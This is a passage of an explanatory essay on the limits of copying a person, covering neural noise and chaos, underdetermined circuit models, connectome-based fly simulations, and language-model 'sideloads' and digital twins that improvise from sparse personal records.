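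The figure of 28 is an estimate based on several measurements, and because the rats were anaesthetised, the experiment couldn't show whether an extra spike would have changed their behaviour. Some parts of the cortex are also much less noisy. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports that in mice actively using their whiskers, the variation in the response to touch was often as low as theoretically possible. Averages also don't hide everything a single neuron does. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites experiments in which rodents detected the stimulation of one cell, although this took a rapid train of spikes.

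### Chaos in model brains

Researchers get conflicting answers when they look for chaos in simulated networks. They measure the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of a very small difference, which corresponds to L in the formula. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* describes one way to estimate it, by running a brain model for 20 seconds, running it again with a tiny disturbance just before the halfway point, and measuring how fast the two runs separate. A positive exponent means chaos, while a negative one means the runs come back together.

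Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found chaos in networks where excitation and inhibition balance each other, as they are thought to in the cortex. But *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) reports that in networks of a simpler model neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire cell, small differences shrank at every firing rate, coupling strength and connection probability. *The Dynamics of Balanced Spiking Neuronal Networks Under Poisson Drive* proves that the exponent is always negative in one version of this model, even though its neurons fire irregularly. The simulated fly described earlier is made of cells of this simple type, so its builders may have determined its sensitivity to small differences when they chose the cell. But a negative exponent does not guarantee that the effect of an extra spike will die out, because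 the exponent describes only vanishingly small differences.

A copy could match its source's firing rates and irregularity of firing and still be far more or less sensitive to small differences. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, built a model neuron in which they could adjust how abruptly a spike begins. As they made the onset more abrupt, the largest Lyapunov exponent first rose and then fell, and in some networks the chaos disappeared, while the firing rates and irregularity hardly changed. They think real cortical neurons are tuned to a regime in which long, nearly stable periods alternate with short bursts of intense chaos. If so, a copy might track its source for a while and then diverge suddenly, instead of drifting away at a steady rate.

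### Different histories and different characters

Even if Ruth's emulation diverges from her within seconds, trivial events could have changed her own life just as easily. If her bus had braked a second later one morning in 1995, her neurons would have fired in a different pattern, and she might have ended up with a different flat or husband. Nobody would say that the delay had made her a different person. If this kind of divergence did make someone a different person, Ruth would become one several times a minute.

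A different history is not proof of a changed character, but experiments on cloned animals suggest that a trivial difference can change one. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. For *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf took 96 newborns from one clonal line and raised a third of them from birth in separate compartments, with shared water and the same food. The rest spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four. At seven weeks, the researchers put each of the 94 surviving fish in an empty round tank on four separate days and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

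Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf expected the isolated clonal fish to show little individuality, but lasting differences between individuals made up about 30% of the variation in the distance swum, and early company did not increase the figure. In *Author Correction* (2026), they reported that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish, but their main findings held when they repeated the analysis with the correct sizes. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, counted 2,522 offspring from 152 broods and found that individual clones also differ consistently in the size of their young and their broods. According to *Nonshared environment*, inbred mice also vary widely despite highly standardised rearing.

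Bierbach and colleagues could not identify why the clones behaved differently. Feedback may have amplified slight differences in temperature, smell or food. The clones may also have differed in which genes were switched on or off, or chance events during development may have made them different. Whatever the cause, differences too small for the experimenters to control became lasting traits.

The cloned fish shared their genes, but each had to grow its own brain, whereas an emulation of Ruth would start with an adult brain. The fish are therefore better evidence about a copy raised from infancy than about one made at retirement.

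### When noise changes the odds

Noise makes the copy inaccurate when it changes the probabilities of the copy's acts, which happens most simply when the copy has more or less noise than its source. Suppose Ruth decides whether to accept the magazine's monthly offer by adding a random disturbance, drawn from a bell curve, to a fixed inclination to accept. She accepts whenever the total is above zero, which happens 70% of the time. Suppose also that she gives ruinous advice only when a similar disturbance is large enough to overcome her judgement, which happens once in 10,000 letters. A copy with the same inclinations and judgement but a different amount of noise would behave as follows.

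| Copy's noise compared with Ruth's | Accepts the offer | Gives ruinous advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | Never |
| 10% less | 72% | 1 letter in 56,000 |
| The same | 70% | 1 letter in 10,000 |
| 10% more | 68% | 1 letter in 2,800 |
| Twice as much | 60% | 1 letter in 32 |

An editor would need thousands of monthly offers to tell 68% from 70%, but the same small amount of extra noise makes ruinous advice more than three times as common.

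The kind of noise also matters, so Shores's extreme events would be important if brains have them. Under a bell curve, a push of five standard deviations in a given direction comes about once in 3.5 million draws. Under Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common distribution with fatter tails, it comes about once in 620 draws when the standard deviation is the same. A builder who used the wrong distribution could get Ruth's everyday choices nearly right but her rarest ones badly wrong.

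Because 1/f noise is correlated over long periods, it affects sequences of acts. Suppose Ruth refuses 30% of the monthly magazine offers overall. If the disturbance is fresh each month, she refuses twice in a row 9% of the time. If it lasts for months, as a low mood might, that figure could be anything up to 30%. A copy with fresh noise each month would then have the right odds for any single offer but too few long runs of refusals.

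A copy can also accidentally lose the source's variability if that variability comes from chaos. *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour* describes a model network in which chaos produces random-looking sequences of simple actions. If Ruth's brain makes some choices this way, and the builder uses a model neuron that removes the chaos without adding random numbers to replace it, the copy may eventually give the same answer every time.

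## Different mechanisms that fit the same measurements

A builder who chooses the wrong model neuron may never notice, because two models can fit every existing measurement and still differ in something nobody has measured. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For example, the networks that Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf simulated had almost the same firing rates whether or not they were chaotic.

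### Two numbers and their product

At one synapse in Ruth's brain, each spike in the sending neuron triggers a release of transmitter with probability p, and each release raises the receiving neuron's voltage by q millivolts. The average effect of a spike is therefore p × q millivolts. A technician who can measure only this average finds that it is 1 millivolt. Infinitely many pairs of values for p and q fit that result.

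| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of release, p | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect of each release, q | 5 mV | 1.25 mV |
| Average effect of a spike | 1 mV | 1 mV |
| Average effect after a drug doubles p (up to a maximum of 1) | 2 mV | 1.25 mV |
| Chance that one spike fires a neuron that needs 3 mV | 20% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of the effect | 2 mV | 0.5 mV |

Measuring the average response more precisely would not show whether Ruth's synapse is like A or B, since both give exactly 1 millivolt. But if it is like A and the builder chose B, the copy will react too weakly when it and Ruth both take the drug. A technician could tell A from B by recording single responses instead of their average, because single responses vary four times as much under A (last row of the table).

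*Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) gives a similar case with two populations of simulated neurons, each receiving input from itself and from the other. When both have the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations, their activity determines only the sum of the squares of the two input strengths. Any combination with the same sum fits equally well, including input entirely from the population itself or entirely from the other one. In one example, the populations were not connected to each other, and the method for inferring the strengths still recovered the right ones because chance had made the populations' activity slightly different.

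Unrecorded neurons create the same ambiguity. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) describes two circuits. In the first, neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and a hidden neuron 3, which inhibits neuron 2. In the second, neuron 3 no longer depends on its own recent firing, and a hidden neuron 4 inhibits it. Someone who recorded only neurons 1 and 2 would measure nearly the same influence of one on the other in both circuits. A drug that silenced neuron 4 would change that influence only in the second circuit.

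### The crab's stomach

The best-known biological example is a small cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Three types of cell fire bursts one after another in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that versions with very different synapses and cell properties could produce almost the same rhythm.

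*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar spread in simpler model circuits. In one set, the three cells in every circuit started and stopped firing in the same order, the one commonly seen in real crabs. Yet seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

Neuroscientists use the term "degeneracy" for this many-to-one relation between parameters and behaviour. It makes a circuit robust, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, but harder to predict under stress. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons that behave alike in isolation can have very different parameters, so their responses to an identical disturbance are "highly variable and unpredictable".

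*Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* adds temperature sensitivity to a model of the crab circuit in which each cell has eight types of electrical current. Two circuits can produce the same rhythm with different mixtures of these currents. If warming changes each type by a different amount, the two circuits may react differently to heat, even if someone copying them saw no reason to distinguish them at a comfortable temperature.

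*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the crab circuit's rhythm survives changes in the connections between cells better than changes in the cells' own currents. A wiring diagram made from a brain scan shows the connections but not the currents. If larger brains are like the crab's circuit in this respect, the scan will miss the properties that a copy most needs to reproduce accurately.

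An animal's parameters don't stay fixed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that neurons constantly replace their channel proteins, while feedback adjusts their currents and synapses to keep the circuit working. Ruth's neurons surely have different settings now than they did in 1995, yet she still answers letters in much the same way. Her copy may therefore not need her exact parameters, as long as it responds as she would in the conditions it will meet. It may also need the feedback that keeps adjusting them.

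### How much the wiring settles

A wiring diagram rules out many mechanisms but usually leaves more than one possible. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network represented the brain, and a "student" network had the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity and found that the shared wiring was often not enough to make the student behave like the teacher, even when the networks performed a specific task.

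Recordings of a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity. A neuron's activity depends on the neurons that feed it, so a student that matches the recorded cells has to get much of the rest right too. According to a summary of the work on the seminar site World Wide (2024), researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are most worth recording, which would help anyone planning to scan a brain, since the recordings have to be made first. But the teacher in these experiments was an artificial network, and the student had its wiring without error. Ruth's brain is biological and a scan of it will contain errors, so nobody knows how many of her neurons would be enough.

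Attempts to predict activity in real nervous systems from their wiring have had mixed results. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a complete wiring diagram, yet signals spread through its nervous system differently than the diagram predicts, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with training on a visual task. The model predicted the activity of real neurons. The paper also showed that this approach is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as is the case in every nervous system studied so far.

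*Connectomes*, a review of wiring diagrams, describes a simulation built from such a diagram as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". The builder must supply whatever the diagram omits, including whether each connection excites or inhibits and how strong it is.

### What the fly models were compared with

The model behind most of the recent virtual flies copies little from the fly's brain besides its wiring. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's brain, all with identical properties. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. That multiplier is the model's only free parameter, and they chose a value at which sugar on the fly's mouthparts activates the motor neuron that lifts its proboscis. When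 they shuffled the connection strengths, only one of 100 simulations still activated that neuron.

The team then checked 164 predictions against experiments on living flies, and 91% were right. Most of these came from a screen in which the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but always predicting no movement would have scored 87%, because only 14 types moved the proboscis. Better evidence is that ten of the 11 types the model predicted would move the proboscis did so. Outside the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

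Its errors also have identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating a cell that inhibits others has no effect. In a living fly, inhibiting an inhibitory cell can release a movement, and the team suspects the model missed a cell type called Phantom because it can't reproduce this effect. Another cell type probably works through a neuropeptide, a slower chemical signal that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues themselves cite the crab's stomach circuit as a reason to think wiring "constrains, but does not dictate" a mechanism.

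Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company gave this model a body. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and what the body touches or tastes feeds back into the brain model. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon reads only a handful, such as two types for steering and one for forward speed, and passes their activity to controllers already trained to move like a fly. Eon acknowledges that it chose the links between neurons and movements by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. It calls the flickering visual system in its video, which comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' model, "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

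The critics mainly object that such a body would make almost any brain look good. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model without changing the video much. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers smooth out errors in their input signals, and that the environment may allow only one sensible action at a time. The foundation wants evidence from inside the brain model, such as whether its neurons fire in the patterns biologists have recorded. Eon's chief executive has replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, as the critics say, Shiu and colleagues' model was already a partial upload before Eon used it.

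Eon's own account is much more modest than its chief executive's announcement. It describes the fly as a demonstration and says the result does not prove that wiring alone can produce the fly's full behaviour. It does not report what happens when the wiring is shuffled, which would be the obvious test to answer the critics. Reviewers asked for the same test in *The digital sphinx*, which put a worm's wiring into a fly's body to mock claims like Eon's. The paper suggested that a random network would have worked just as well, but it had not tested one. One reviewer asked how the researchers would have known their model was meaningless if they had not built it that way on purpose.

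When Minnick and colleagues shuffled the wiring of their model fly, it became much worse at finding odours, but another of their experiments shows that the task requires little of the brain. A fixed rule in the model computes each turn from the difference in smell between left and right, and the brain mainly contributes one number, which expresses how attractive the odour is. When the team removed the memory centre, which has some 4,600 neurons, the fly reached none of the three odour sources in a small arena. With the memory centre still removed, they held the number at 1.44, close to its usual 1.41, and the fly reached all three sources in each of 20 runs, so a constant was enough to replace those neurons in that arena.

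| Model | Source of the wiring | What the builders added | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | One adult fly's brain | One synaptic weight and identical model neurons | Experiments on other flies, and shuffled connection strengths |
| Minnick and colleagues | One female's brain and nerve cord | Two rules linking the network to a ready-made body | Known roles of 15 pathways in other flies, and shuffled wiring |
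| Eon Systems | Shiu and colleagues' model, with a visual system based on a typical circuit | Hand-chosen links to trained movement controllers | No measurements of a living fly beyond those behind its parts |

None of the three teams, including Minnick and colleagues, tested whether its model behaved like the particular fly whose brain supplied the wiring, so the evidence for all three models concerns only how flies typically behave.

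### Missed synapses and lost memories

Learning is one way to distinguish a working memory centre from a constant, because a constant can't learn. Flies learn to avoid an odour by weakening the synapses that lead out of the memory centre. Minnick and colleagues added this mechanism to a version of their model in which they had already weakened one class of synapse in the odour pathway, so that the memory cells would respond to odours more like a real fly's. Twenty simulated flies received an odour together with a punishment signal, and another twenty received the punishment signal alone. The average strength of the learning connections ended at 0.195 millivolts in the first group and 0.508 millivolts in the second. Afterwards, none of the first group reached the source of the odour, while all of the second did.

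All forty flies had the same wiring diagram, so a scan that recorded only which neurons connect, and through how many synapses, could not have distinguished a fly that feared the odour from one that liked it. In a living animal, learning may also change the size or number of synapses, which a better scan could detect. But a copy of Ruth built from synapse counts alone might lack the lesson she learned from her brother-in-law, even if it had her neurons.

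Scans also miss some synapses. In the fly that Minnick and colleagues used, the software found an average of 36.6 outgoing links for each memory cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier scan. If the earlier figure is right, and the software had an independent chance of about 18% of finding each synapse, it would miss every synapse in 36% of connections that have five and in about 2% of connections that have twenty. A builder could restore the average strength by multiplying the strengths of the detected connections by about five, but this would not restore the connections whose synapses were all missed.

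If some of the lost connections stored what the fly had learned, its copy would have lost those memories. This is an inference, because nobody has trained a fly, scanned it and tested whether the copy remembers. Minnick and colleagues trained their simulated flies after building them, so their work doesn't test this.

Better detection and careful checking would reduce the problem but would be expensive. Asimov Press cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and having people correct the software's tracing of its neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

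### Copying a living brain

A scan fine enough to show synapses can't track Ruth's brain while she is alive. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarises a 2026 review of this problem by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*. They use "digital twin brain" to mean a model of one living person's brain that is kept up to date with new measurements. They propose ranking such models on a "measurement-defined emulation scale", based on how fine, complete and easy to update the underlying measurements are, rather than how many neurons the computer can simulate.

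They expect human models to combine several imperfect sources: electron microscopy of a few small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the person's whole brain. The MRI scan is of Ruth's own brain, but it doesn't show synapses. The statistical maps describe typical circuits, so where the model relies on them, it will have a typical person's connections. Its builders could fill in the missing detail in a vast number of ways that all fit her MRI scan.

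The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that the Fudan team's simulation of 86 billion neurons reproduced aspects of the brain's activity at rest. It also describes a 2025 model that processed recordings from the surface of macaques' brains in real time and distinguished waking from anaesthesia. According to the article, only 18 of 149 medical studies of "digital twins" met a standard that required a personalized model, regular updates and the ability to predict.

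Updating the model should help with underdetermination, because each new measurement could rule out a mechanism that fitted all the earlier ones. The review's long-term goal is a loop in which the model predicts what the brain will do, and researchers check the prediction and use the errors to correct the model. How much this helps depends on the conditions in which they measure the brain. A thousand recordings of Ruth resting in a scanner may rule out no more mechanisms than the first ten did, whereas one recording of her under stress might rule out half of those that remain.

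### The same problem in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification, a term that D'Amour and colleagues at Google popularized in 2020. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers scored almost equally well on ordinary test pictures but less equally on corrupted ones, such as pixelated pictures, so researchers could not tell from the ordinary test which classifier would do best on corrupted pictures.

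*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to turn the same inputs into the same outputs did so with structurally different mechanisms. It warns that analysing a single trained network may lead to overly specific conclusions about how the task is done. Neuroscientists who fit one model to one brain run the same risk.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) examines how freely a network's parameters can change without affecting its behaviour. It also uses a teacher and a student, but varies the student's size. While the student is smaller than the teacher, a large share of the possible changes to its parameters affect its behaviour. Once it is as large as the teacher, extra parameters add few new ways to change its behaviour. The changes that have no effect mostly involve many parameters at once, so deleting single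 units or connections doesn't remove them. For example, one parameter can go up while another goes down, keeping their product the same.

Ruth's newspaper could apply this by training ten copies from different random starting points. If they all scored equally well on old columns but gave ten different answers to the letter about the collapsed bank, the record would not be enough to determine what she would say. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the record is enough, because all ten copies share a prior and could make the same mistake.

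### Do mechanistic copies generalise better?

Supporters of whole-brain emulation argue that a copy that reproduces the source's mechanism will also behave like the source in situations nobody has tested. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares an emulation to software that runs Nintendo 64 games on a laptop. The software recreates the logic of the console's hardware, so a game runs as it would on the original machine, even in parts the emulator's programmers never played. On this argument, a brain emulation accurate to the necessary level would be "trustworthy by construction".

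The argument is valid, but it assumes that the builder has found the right mechanism. People designed the console, and a programmer can compare the software with a real one as often as necessary. Someone emulating a brain has no design documents, and several mechanisms fit the measurements. An emulation built on the wrong mechanism is not guaranteed to match the brain in new situations, and it may be more misleading than a statistical copy because it looks like the real thing.

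Some evidence nevertheless suggests that biological detail helps. Shiu and colleagues' model predicted that Ir94e taste neurons, which other researchers had thought promoted attraction, would suppress feeding. It also predicted that, unlike bitter-taste neurons, they would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The team had set the model's one free parameter using only sugar, so the wiring must have supplied most of the information.

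*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* makes a more direct comparison between a standard neural network and versions with biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons that fire in spikes. It tests how well each predicts the effect of disturbing neurons with light. Some of the biological features improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice, but others did not. This is good evidence that the right detail can help under new conditions, though it doesn't support the idea that any added detail will.

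Neither result concerns copies of individuals. To test such copies, researchers could record one fly's choices among odours, both in ordinary conditions and after training, in heat or with a type of neuron switched off. They would have to make all these recordings before the scan. One team would then build a mechanistic copy from the scan and the recordings made in ordinary conditions, while another fitted a statistical model to the same recordings. Both teams would have to commit to predictions before seeing what the fly did in the unusual conditions.

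If the mechanistic copy predicted the fly better in those conditions, its supporters would have the evidence they need. The researchers should also test a copy made from a second fly, and a copy of the first fly with its wiring shuffled. If the second fly's copy predicted the first fly just as well, the scan would have captured a typical fly rather than the individual. If the shuffled copy also predicted it as well, the measured connections would have contributed nothing to the predictions.

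## How a copy fills gaps in the record

When Ruth's record doesn't settle what she would do, her copy improvises. It uses the same process that produces its other answers, but relies more on the prior and less on the record.

### Two refusals or two hundred

Suppose that television producers start inviting Ruth onto their programmes, and the copy handles her replies. Its builder doesn't know what she thinks of television, but believes that columnists in general accept such invitations 80% of the time. The builder expresses this as a Beta(8,2) distribution, which treats the general belief as if Ruth had already received ten invitations, accepting eight and refusing two. The copy then adds her real replies to these counts:

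P(she accepts the next invitation) = (8 + acceptances) / (10 + invitations)

| Ruth's replies in the record | Chance that she accepts the next invitation | 90% range for her true rate of acceptance | Weight of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 57–96% | 100% |
| 2 refusals | 67% | 44–87% | 83% |
| 7 refusals | 47% | 28–67% | 59% |
| 200 refusals | 4% | 2–6% | 5% |

After two refusals, the copy still predicts that she will probably accept. If it always gives the most probable answer, it will accept on her behalf, even though she has turned down every invitation she has received. Its answer changes only after seven refusals in a row.

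The producer who gets the reply can't tell how much evidence lies behind it. "I'd be delighted to come" (with two refusals in the record) and "I'm afraid I don't do television" (with 200) are equally fluent, and neither shows the range in the table's third column. The copy writes fluently because of the language model's training and thirty years of Ruth's prose, but its decision may rest on two short notes. It can therefore sound exactly like Ruth while guessing what she would do.

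Peng and colleagues describe digital twins in the same terms, with the person's data as evidence that updates the language model's prior, although a twin doesn't calculate this formula. Nobody can inspect the model to find out whether its prior carries as much weight as ten invitations or ten thousand.

### Kinds of gap

The formula also assumes that the replies in the record are a representative sample of what Ruth does, even if a small one. Often they aren't, and then collecting more replies of the same kind may not help.

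Rare situations, such as the collapse of a reader's bank, are the simplest case. Even with another thousand columns about mortgages in the record, the copy's answer about a bank collapse would still depend almost entirely on the prior.

Private thoughts are missing for a different reason. They happened often, but nobody wrote them down. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024), a guide to copying a person with a very long prompt, notes that even recording someone around the clock would miss many of the most important events, which happened long ago, in private or in the person's head. These gaps affect how the copy behaves as well as what it knows about the person's life. Suppose Ruth never recommended a particular investment because she feared a lawsuit, but the copy attributes her silence to prudence. If the law changes to remove that risk, Ruth may start recommending the investment while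 the copy still avoids it.

Ruth may also have avoided a subject, perhaps by throwing away every letter about divorce. Her printed columns would look the same if nobody had ever asked about it. The copy should decline the subject if she always did, but work out what she would have advised if nobody asked. The newspaper could tell which had happened if it had kept the letters she didn't answer. Turchin and Sitelew's copy had a related fault. It concentrated on answering whatever anybody asked, often without considering whether the question was appropriate or deserved only a partial answer.

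Public writing can misrepresent private conduct. Suppose Ruth has published 200 columns against lending to relatives but lends her brother-in-law money every Christmas. If the copy starts from the same Beta(8,2) prior and counts each column as a refusal to lend, it will estimate a 4% chance that she lends. Further columns will make it more certain without making it more accurate. This error matters little if the newspaper only uses the copy to write more columns, but it would matter if the copy managed Ruth's money. Turchin and Sitelew warn that social media mostly presents a curated public image, and they advise telling the model to be sceptical of what people write about themselves.

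Facts in the record can also be out of date. If Ruth accepted 100 invitations in her thirties and has refused all five since, the formula gives a 94% probability that she will accept the next one, because it ignores dates. The builder could give recent replies more weight, but would have to decide how quickly to discount older ones. The right rate depends on the trait, since her taste in television might change in a year while her accent stays the same for life.

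### The copy of Alexey Turchin

Alexey Turchin, who writes about immortality and global risks, built a copy of himself by sideloading in 2024. The language models he used, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. He gave them general instructions, a file of facts about himself, a sample of his chat logs and, if the model could take it, a longer file of memories, mainly fifteen years of diaries. He added the correct fact when the copy got one wrong, and a rule or an example when it got the tone wrong.

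Turchin and Sitelew, who built the copy, roughly estimated that it was 70% correct on facts and 20% accurate in style and personality, with "near zero" capacity for original insight. Turchin tested facts with standard questions about his kindergarten, school, university and friends, and he had already written down answers to the questions he expected. He estimated that the files held only about 10% of the memories he could have put into words, so the copy would probably score worse on questions he had not anticipated.

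To test style, Turchin judged each answer as "me or not me" and showed samples to two friends. He found that he tired quickly when judging, and he worried that he would start to talk like the copy after long conversations with it, which would make it seem more accurate than it was. To test insight, he asked the copy for an interesting tweet. Usually the result was banal, and nobody responded when he posted it.

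The copy's mistakes show what its improvisations were based on. Turchin asked the copy what it would like to say to readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In its reply, shown in the forum version of *Sideloading*, the copy claims to have been thinking about AI risk since the 1990s. According to the caption, this is false. But it is a likely history for someone with Turchin's interests, so a reader who didn't know him would have no reason to doubt it.

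The copy sometimes followed the model's prior even when it contradicted facts in the record. It was more aggressive and vulgar than Turchin, and it invented memories to match. He attributes this to the model's stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. When asked complex questions, the copy tended to answer like an ordinary AI assistant, with knowledge he didn't have.

The record did make a difference in another case. An automatic transcript of one of Turchin's old diaries gave the name of someone's girlfriend as "Tula". An ordinary language model left the error in place, but the copy corrected the name to "Lada". This is a single example, but a personal record should settle this kind of question, since general knowledge would not reveal the woman's name.

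### The recreation of Igor Kiriluk

Unlike Turchin, Igor Kiriluk could not correct his copy. Kiriluk, an organiser in Moscow's transhumanist and effective altruist circles, died suddenly in September 2022, and friends began to build the copy in January 2026. According to *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, a post by the builder, the record came to about 4,000 pages, including 1,300 pages of scientific publications, 2,000 pages of private communications, and memories, recordings and photographs that his mother provided. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so the builder describes the copy as an imperfect model based on his public activity.

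The copy nevertheless writes fluently about its inner life. In a blog post written at the builder's request, it compared Kiriluk's unfinished dissertation to a phantom pain. Kiriluk may have felt that way, but little in the record could confirm it. Other parts of the copy's inner life are improvised by design. One component picks bodily sensations at random, with a rule against repeating one too soon, and another describes an imaginary garden where the copy lives.

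The record also described Kiriluk's life as it was at one moment. When someone told an early version that an article of his had appeared months ago, it acknowledged the news but later went back to planning to finish the article. The builder added a list of current facts that overrides older material and changes after every conversation. The copy still forgets things, often returns to the unfinished dissertation, and needs manual corrections every day.

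The choice of language model changed the copy's voice even though the record stayed the same. The programming agent Claude Code wrote in an overview of the system that Claude alone produced prose too clean for Kiriluk, while Google's Gemini alone drifted out of character. The final system uses Claude to plan each reply, Gemini to write it and Claude again to edit it. A larger Claude model, Opus, "killed Igor's voice". If two models given the same 4,000 pages sound like different men, some of the copy's voice comes from the model rather than the record.

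A few of Kiriluk's close friends said they could feel his presence in the copy, and one of them, Sergey Kamenev, wrote that it conveyed his style, slang and interests with high accuracy. Other people who knew him reacted badly, and according to the builder this was mostly because of their Christian beliefs or their views about consciousness. These objections would apply equally to a copy that behaved perfectly, so they aren't evidence that this one behaves wrongly. Kamenev's praise is better evidence, but it concerns traits that thousands of pages of messages and articles document well. It is much weaker evidence that the copy would decide as Kiriluk would have in a situation he never wrote about.

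### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Friends' impressions can't show how much of a copy's success comes from the personal record, because the friends never saw a copy made without it. Peng and colleagues compared copies made with and without the record. They used a panel of Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from political donations to hiring by algorithm, and put the same questions to a twin of each participant, which was a copy of GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The team compared the answers of 1,784 participants with those of their twins on 164 measures.

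| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions, including those 14 | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale. The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 is not statistically significant, so adding the other 500 or so answers to the 14 demographic facts did not detectably improve accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins put people in the right order.

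A fuller record can help a company rank its customers by their copies' answers without making those answers more accurate. Suppose two customers with similar backgrounds rate how little control they feel over their lives, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Copies built only from their demographics might both answer 3, while copies built from their full records might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs miss by one point per person, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

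Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's behaviour:

- Too little individuality: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures.
- Stereotyping: on a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer differed from the person's by 0.252 on average, but from that of a twin with only the demographic facts by 0.132.
- Uneven accuracy: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
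- Ideological bias: compared with the people they copied, twins trusted others more, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and objected less to hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising.
- Excessive rationality: twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and avoided some well-known errors of judgement that people make.

The narrow spread of the answers doesn't prove that the model didn't use the record. When a record contains little information about people's answers, the best forecasts for different people should lie close together. A forecast that correlates 0.2 with people's answers has the smallest squared error when its standard deviation is about a fifth of theirs. Narrow variation is still a fault in a twin that is supposed to behave like a person.

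To test how much could be predicted from the record, the team trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method, separately for each question. Unlike the twins, XGBoost learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 participants. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants. A better copying method might therefore extract somewhat more from these records, but on most of the questions the 500 answers left a large gap for any method to fill. People's own inconsistency also limits how accurate any copy can be.

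The prior's influence is especially clear in tests of the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. The twins were probably reproducing published accounts of the famous experiment from the model's training data rather than the participants' own behavior. A builder who tested Ruth's copy only on well-known dilemmas could likewise mistake answers learned from published accounts for Ruth's own.

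The team suggests that several of the distortions come from the underlying language model, but leaves testing this to future research. Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help much. Their best result was a correlation of 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

### Low error without individuality

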